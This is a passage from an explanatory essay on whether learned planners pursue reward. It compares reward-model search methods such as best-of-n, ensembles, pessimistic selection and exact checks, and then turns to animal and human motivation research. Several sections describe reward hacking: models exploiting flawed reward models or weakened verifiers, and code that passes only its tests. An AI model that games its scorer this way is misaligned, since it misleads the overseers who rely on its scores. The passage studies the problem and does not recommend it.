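The comparison shows that the choice of scorer matters a great deal, but it is weaker evidence for the formula. The formula assumes that only one candidate is correct, so the share of correct candidates shrinks as the pool grows. If that share stayed the same, independent errors could make selection less useful but never worse than picking at random. A real drop below the accuracy of a single solution would then mean that the confidence score systematically favours wrong steps, perhaps because they are worded in a common way. Chance could also explain Llama's drop, because the standard error of its result at width four was 3.4 points. Dalal and colleagues didn't test wider searches, which would have taken too much computing time, so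 the width at which the process reward model stops helping is unknown.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step scores and tree search

The Chinese company DeepSeek used fixed rules to calculate rewards for mathematics, code and logic tasks when it trained R1, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For code, it ran the submission against test cases. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for these tasks because it had found that large-scale reinforcement learning exploited the errors of such models, and because retraining them was expensive.

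*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek also tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search early in the project. It dropped process reward models because individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define and intermediate steps are hard to check. Using a learned model to judge steps also led to reward hacking, where poor work gets high scores. Tree search needed a value model to guide it, and DeepSeek found the value model so hard to train that the language model couldn't keep improving through search. AlphaZero does improve through search, but its value estimate learns from the exact results of games with simple, fixed moves.

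Training with rule-based rewards raised the score of R1-Zero, an early version of R1, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 problems of AIME, a United States mathematics competition. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it further to 86.7 per cent. Like search against a reward model, this method samples many answers, but it selects one by counting votes.

DeepSeek did train two reward models, one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and one for harmlessness on 106,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on the learned scores could lead to reward hacking.

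Most of this evidence concerns training, which can push a model much further toward a scorer's errors than choosing among a few answers does. The failed attempts also came from one company, early in one project. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* and Dalal and colleagues' experiments show that step scores can still improve a search of modest width.

### Ensembles, pessimism and weaker selection

Developers can make a search more resistant to errors by using an ensemble of several reward models. Suppose three models give answer A scores of 7, 7 and 7, and answer B scores of 10, 9 and 4. The average favours B, at 7.7. If the program uses the lowest score instead, it picks A, because one model gave B only a 4. As with several critics, this can't detect an error that all the models share. Aouad and colleagues note that ensembles can reduce overoptimization, and cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues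 whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Pessimistic selection works with a single reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a method that limits how far the chosen answers may depart from the language model's usual ones, measured by χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy could, once in every 100 tries, give an answer that scores over 1,000, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. That policy's χ² divergence is about 100,000, because χ² divergence grows steeply when a very rare answer becomes much more likely. A penalty based on χ² divergence would therefore rule the policy out.

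The method enforces this limit by randomly accepting or rejecting sampled answers, with probabilities that depend on their scores. In experiments, best-of-n eventually got worse as n grew, while the pessimistic method did not. The theory also shows that best-of-n can do as well as any method if developers choose n well and the language model is likely enough to write the good answers.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses how to choose n. It derives conditions under which stronger selection must eventually lower true reward, and presents HedgeTune, a procedure that looks for the best strength of selection. In the example where the gold score peaks at about 1,400 answers, the best n would be about 1,400. The learned score keeps rising past that point, so developers need a separate measure of quality to find it. In tests, tuned selection significantly outperformed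 standard best-of-n with little extra computation.

Pessimism can also make a program miss its best answers, so *Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies how pessimistic the program should be. The right level depends on the reward model's accuracy and on how the candidates' scores are distributed, so developers can't choose it from the reward model's average accuracy alone.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge methods by win rate, which is based on how often one answer beats another. They argue that win rate is closer than average true reward to how developers train and test reward models. Best-of-n is open to reward hacking by this standard too, and they propose a variant that provably removes this vulnerability.

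A program that uses any of these methods is still a planner with an explicit rule. An ensemble changes the score, a χ² penalty limits how much the score can influence the program's choice, and a smaller n leaves fewer answers to choose from. None of them gives the program access to the quality that the score is meant to estimate.

### Exact checks

Some tasks provide access to an exact check. A proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, and a program can run code against tests. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies searches that have both a learned score that takes few resources to compute and an exact check that takes many. The reward model ranks the candidates, and the check determines which are correct.

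Suppose 5 of 100 candidate proofs are correct. A program that checks them in random order needs about 17 checks on average to find a correct one. If the program follows a reward model's ranking instead, and the model ranks a correct proof third, it needs at most three checks. If the model ranks all the correct proofs last, the program needs 96 checks but still returns a correct proof. The learned score therefore affects how long the search takes but not whether the program returns a correct proof, unless it has to stop early.

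In this design, the planner maximizes exact reward, much as AlphaZero does in lines of play that reach the end of a game. But a check gives exact results only for what it tests. Code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, so a search through many candidate programs may find one that works only on the tests.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the effect of weakening the check used to train a model. The model's true score on problems kept out of training started at 0.731. After 150 training steps with an exact check of its reasoning, it averaged 0.871. After 150 steps with one weakened version, the model scored 0.940 on the weakened check, but its true score had fallen to 0.667. Another weakened version did no harm, so the effect depends on what the check misses. These results come from training, but a planner that used the first weakened check would also accept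 the wrong answers that the check passes.

### Deployed systems and models that reason in text

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes repeated sampling, combining answers and selecting among them as widely deployed methods, and Sriraman and Block describe best-of-n the same way. The first group includes majority voting, which uses no reward model, so these general statements don't establish how often a commercial chatbot searches against a learned score before it answers.

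A model that reasons in text is a different case, even though its output can look like a search. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer and began to include checks of earlier steps and attempts at alternative solutions. In one example, the model stopped partway through an equation, wrote "wait" and began re-examining its work. The network wrote every word, including those that abandoned one approach for another, with no hand-written code to score the alternatives and pick the highest-scoring one. Training shaped whatever made the network switch approaches.

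R1-Zero is therefore a policy that may plan internally, and the reinforcement argument applies to it in its original form. Its training rewarded correct final answers and the required format. The trained network may favour steps that make a correct answer more likely, or that resemble steps in rewarded solutions. Its written reasoning may give evidence about this, but doesn't define an objective the way a line of code does in best-of-n.

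Developers can also combine the two by drawing several answers from a reasoning model and choosing among them with a reward model. The code then specifies what the final choice maximizes, but not what guided the reasoning behind each answer. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models. If training had taught a model to write whatever the reward model scores highly, it would already have selected for that score much more strongly than a choice among four answers does. The formula for n = 4 would not count that earlier selection.

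## Evidence from animals and people

Animals and people also plan, but they have no code that researchers can read to see what they maximize. Both learn from rewards such as food, warmth and relief from pain, yet people often turn down pleasures they know they could have. Researchers disagree about why. If Turner's argument applies to people, they pursue the things that once brought reward, such as the company of friends, instead of reward itself. Others think people do pursue reward but predict it badly. Byrnes, whose dilemma concerned value functions that predict reward too well, thinks people follow a learned rating that experience only partly aligns with reward.

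### Dopamine and prediction errors

According to the standard account, the brain cells that release dopamine signal errors in predicting reward. They fire faster than usual when an outcome is better than the animal predicted and more slowly when it is worse. The signal adjusts the prediction, much like the difference in brackets in the temporal-difference formula, and disappears once the animal predicts the reward correctly. If this account is right, an animal can learn from dopamine without seeking it.

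The size of the reward also depends on the state of the animal's body. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes dopamine cells in rats that tasted a salty solution. Normally, the cells' activity fell below its resting level and the rats licked less. When the rats were short of sodium, they licked vigorously, and the activity peaked even higher than it had for sugar. A value that a rat learned while it had enough sodium can therefore be badly wrong a day later if the rat has since run short.

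### Stored and recomputed values

Outcome devaluation experiments test whether an animal notices such a change. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then give it the food without the lever and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill, so it comes to dislike the food. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* alternated the lithium chloride days with days on which the rat got a different food and a harmless injection. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces anything.

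The experimenters withhold the food in the last step because the rat could otherwise learn during the test that pressing leads to food it now dislikes. Suppose training gave the lever a stored value of 5, and the illness then lowered the food's value to −3. A rat that uses the stored value keeps pressing, while a rat that predicts the food and looks up its current value gets −3 and stops. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, call the first method model-free and the second model-based.

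Rats sometimes choose actions according to how much they currently value the outcome, and sometimes don't. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson reported that rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed a lever less than other rats did. *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* describes rats that could choose between levers for cocaine and for the sweetener saccharin, and that chose cocaine only about 27 per cent of the time. Three days of lithium chloride cut their saccharin intake from 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres. But when neither lever delivered anything, they still pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever, as did rats without the aversion. They had learned that saccharin was now unpleasant, since they drank so little of it, but this didn't affect which lever they pressed.

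New experience can correct the stored value. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as often as rats without one when pressing produced no pellets. They pressed less once pressing produced pellets again.

Dayan and Berridge suggest why a brain would use both methods. Looking ahead makes good use of limited experience but takes a lot of computation, whereas a stored value is available immediately but becomes accurate only after long training. The brain might rely on whichever method is less uncertain, so it would tend to look ahead early in training and use stored values later.

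However, a rat that stops pressing the lever isn't necessarily pursuing reward. It is now relying on the value of the food instead of the value of the lever, and it had to learn the food's value too, by getting ill. Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, describes an experiment by Dickinson and Balleine in which some rats had not learned the value of sugar water when thirsty. While hungry, the rats learned that a lever brought sugar water and a chain brought food pellets. When the experimenters tested them thirsty instead of hungry, only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty clearly preferred the lever. The others pressed it no more often than they pulled the chain.

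### The salt experiment

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports a case where rats did not need such experience. The study used 12 rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a solution three times as salty as seawater was squirted into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third by nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

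After at least 50 such pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that create a strong appetite for salt. The next day, they presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it within seconds. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day, but didn't change their behaviour toward the other two levers. When their sodium levels had recovered some days later, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever.

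A stored value can't explain the sudden approach. All the rats' experiences with the lever had been bad, so a critic that had learned from them would still have given it a negative value. Robinson and Berridge use a formula that adds the state of the body:

value of the cue = r + log κ + γ · V(next state)

Here r is the value the rat has learned, and κ depends on its present need. If r is −3 and we ignore the last term, the cue is worth −3 to a rat with enough salt, because its κ is 1 and the logarithm is 0. If the need for salt raises κ to 150, the logarithm is about 5 and the cue is worth about +2. The formula describes the reversal but doesn't explain how the brain matches the need to the right cue. The change has to be specific to salt, because the sugar lever did not become more attractive.

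Dayan and Berridge point out that the rats could predict the taste of salt but had no memory of liking it at that strength. Byrnes concludes that rats have an innate circuit that makes salt good when the body lacks it. If so, a fixed rule scored the outcome the rat predicted and overrode its learned value, much as the rules of chess override AlphaZero's estimate when its search reaches the end of a game. A brain's choices can therefore depart from its stored estimates, even without new learning.

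Gnawing the lever involved little planning, though, since the lever wasn't salty and pressing it had never produced salt. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier studies in which rats with a new need for salt failed to choose actions that would get it until they had tasted salt while they needed it. In other studies, such rats did work for salt or return to places where they had found it. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, they will also drink a bitter or sour liquid that experimenters once mixed with salt, even when it no longer contains any. The effect of bodily need on learned cues is therefore well supported, but its effect on longer plans is less clear.

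Byrnes thinks the difference depends on how soon the outcome follows. In the salt experiment, the squirt came as soon as the lever withdrew, after eight seconds. In the thirst experiment, the rat had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open its flap. Balleine had noticed in a 1992 study that these two steps could give opposite results:

| Hunger in training | Hunger in the test | Pressing the lever | Opening the flap |
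|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Full | Often | Did not open it |
| Full | Hungry | Slowly | Often |

The lever presses depended on the food's old value, while the flap openings depended on its current value. Byrnes acknowledges that the flap may simply have smelled of food, but he also cites a more careful 1995 study of the question. In that study, experience of the food in the new state mattered much more for the step farther from the food than for the nearer one.

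Dickinson himself had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon in the afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick in the evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth. He had acted on the old value of watermelon until the last few steps of his plan.

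### Byrnes's model of motivation

Byrnes uses these results in a wider theory of motivation. He describes the brain as running a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented, as he puts it in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. Innate drives supply the reward, mostly through circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and all human desires ultimately come from them. A decision works as follows:

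1. The cortex generates a thought, which can be a memory, an idea or a plan.
2. Learned assessors rate it. One predicts how good it is overall, and many others predict specific reactions, such as salivating or crying.
3. Innate circuits combine these ratings with the state of the body and give a verdict. They usually accept the overall rating but can override it, as in the salt experiment.
4. If the verdict is good, the thought persists and can lead to action. If it is bad, the brain drops the thought and generates another.

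This procedure compares options partly one after another, unlike best-of-n. Byrnes cites recordings from rats at a fork in a maze. The rats' brain activity represented first one path and then the other.

His main example is a slice of princess cake. At the first bite, innate circuits respond to the taste more strongly than his assessors had predicted, and the error raises their rating of the thought of eating this cake. A later daydream about the cake therefore gets a slightly good rating. Suppose the daydream scores 1, an idea for getting some cake scores 2, a decision to order it scores 4, and lifting a forkful scores 8. Each step replaces a thought with a better-rated one, so he ends up ordering the cake. The earlier steps have gained value because they often come before the later ones, just as temporal-difference learning spreads value back along a path.

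One objection is that a brain that worked this way should just daydream, because a vivid fantasy of eating cake resembles eating cake more than a trip to a cash machine does. Byrnes replies that the brain has some signal that distinguishes workable plans from fantasies, and that the assessors learn early in life which of the two tends to lead to good outcomes. Fantasies keep a little value because they sometimes turn into plans.

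This part of the model is conjecture. In his January 2026 revision, Byrnes no longer commits to what the signal is, and he says his account of this step relies on intuition. The division into learned assessors and innate circuits is also his own view, not settled neuroscience. The evidence for prediction errors and the salt effect doesn't depend on it.

If the model is right, people can know that something would be highly rewarding and still not want it. Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would produce intense feelings, but he feels mostly indifferent about taking it. Reading about the drug has changed his beliefs but not his assessors, which learn mainly from direct experience. His planner therefore follows the learned rating even though he expects a larger reward.

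People can also want reward itself. They have a concept of feeling good, and that concept can get a high rating like any other. Byrnes thinks almost everyone wants to feel good to some extent, but that few people want nothing else.

### Refusing a life of artificial pleasure

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. Most people say they would refuse to enter it, which seems to show that they care about more than pleasure.

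Surveys suggest that part of this refusal comes from attachment to the status quo. When researchers ask people to imagine that they have been living in such a machine all along, many choose to stay. Suppose 80 per cent of people refuse to enter and 50 per cent of a similar group choose to leave. If nobody prefers change for its own sake, 50 per cent prefer reality in either case, 20 per cent prefer the machine, and the other 30 per cent prefer whichever life they already have. With these invented figures, attachment to the status quo accounts for three-eighths of the refusals.

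The remaining refusals are still weak evidence about what people pursue, because the surveys record what people say about an imaginary choice, and some respondents may doubt that the machine would keep working.

Another explanation, from those who think people pursue reward but plan badly, is that people imagine a few striking outcomes and roughly average the rewards they predict for them. Suppose the machine offers one day of guilt about leaving the family, worth −50, followed by 1,000 pleasant days worth 1 each, for a total of 950. Someone who pictures the day of guilt and only three of the pleasant days gets an average of about −12 and refuses. A better planner would add up the rewards correctly and go in. Supporters of this view cite sophisticated hedonists with plenty of time and money, who say they love new experiences in general. This evidence is anecdotal, and such people may have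 had unusual tastes to begin with.

On Turner's reading, the person refuses because she cares about her family. Reward may have helped form that concern, but she now pursues her family's welfare, so correcting her arithmetic wouldn't change her choice. Her choice after accepting the full total of 950 would show which reading is right, just as a planner's behavior would once it had access to exact reward. The surveys can't test this unless they establish that people believe the total.

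Under Byrnes's model, telling her the total would have little effect, but a day in the machine might have a large one. In the 1950s, rats that could stimulate certain parts of their own brains by pressing a lever kept pressing for as long as 24 hours without stopping to eat or drink. The rats had felt the stimulation, whereas people who answer a survey have only read about the machine. Someone might refuse to try the machine for a day because she expects she would not want to leave. Her refusal would fit Turner's reading well, but she could also be pursuing reward if she expects the machine to break down.
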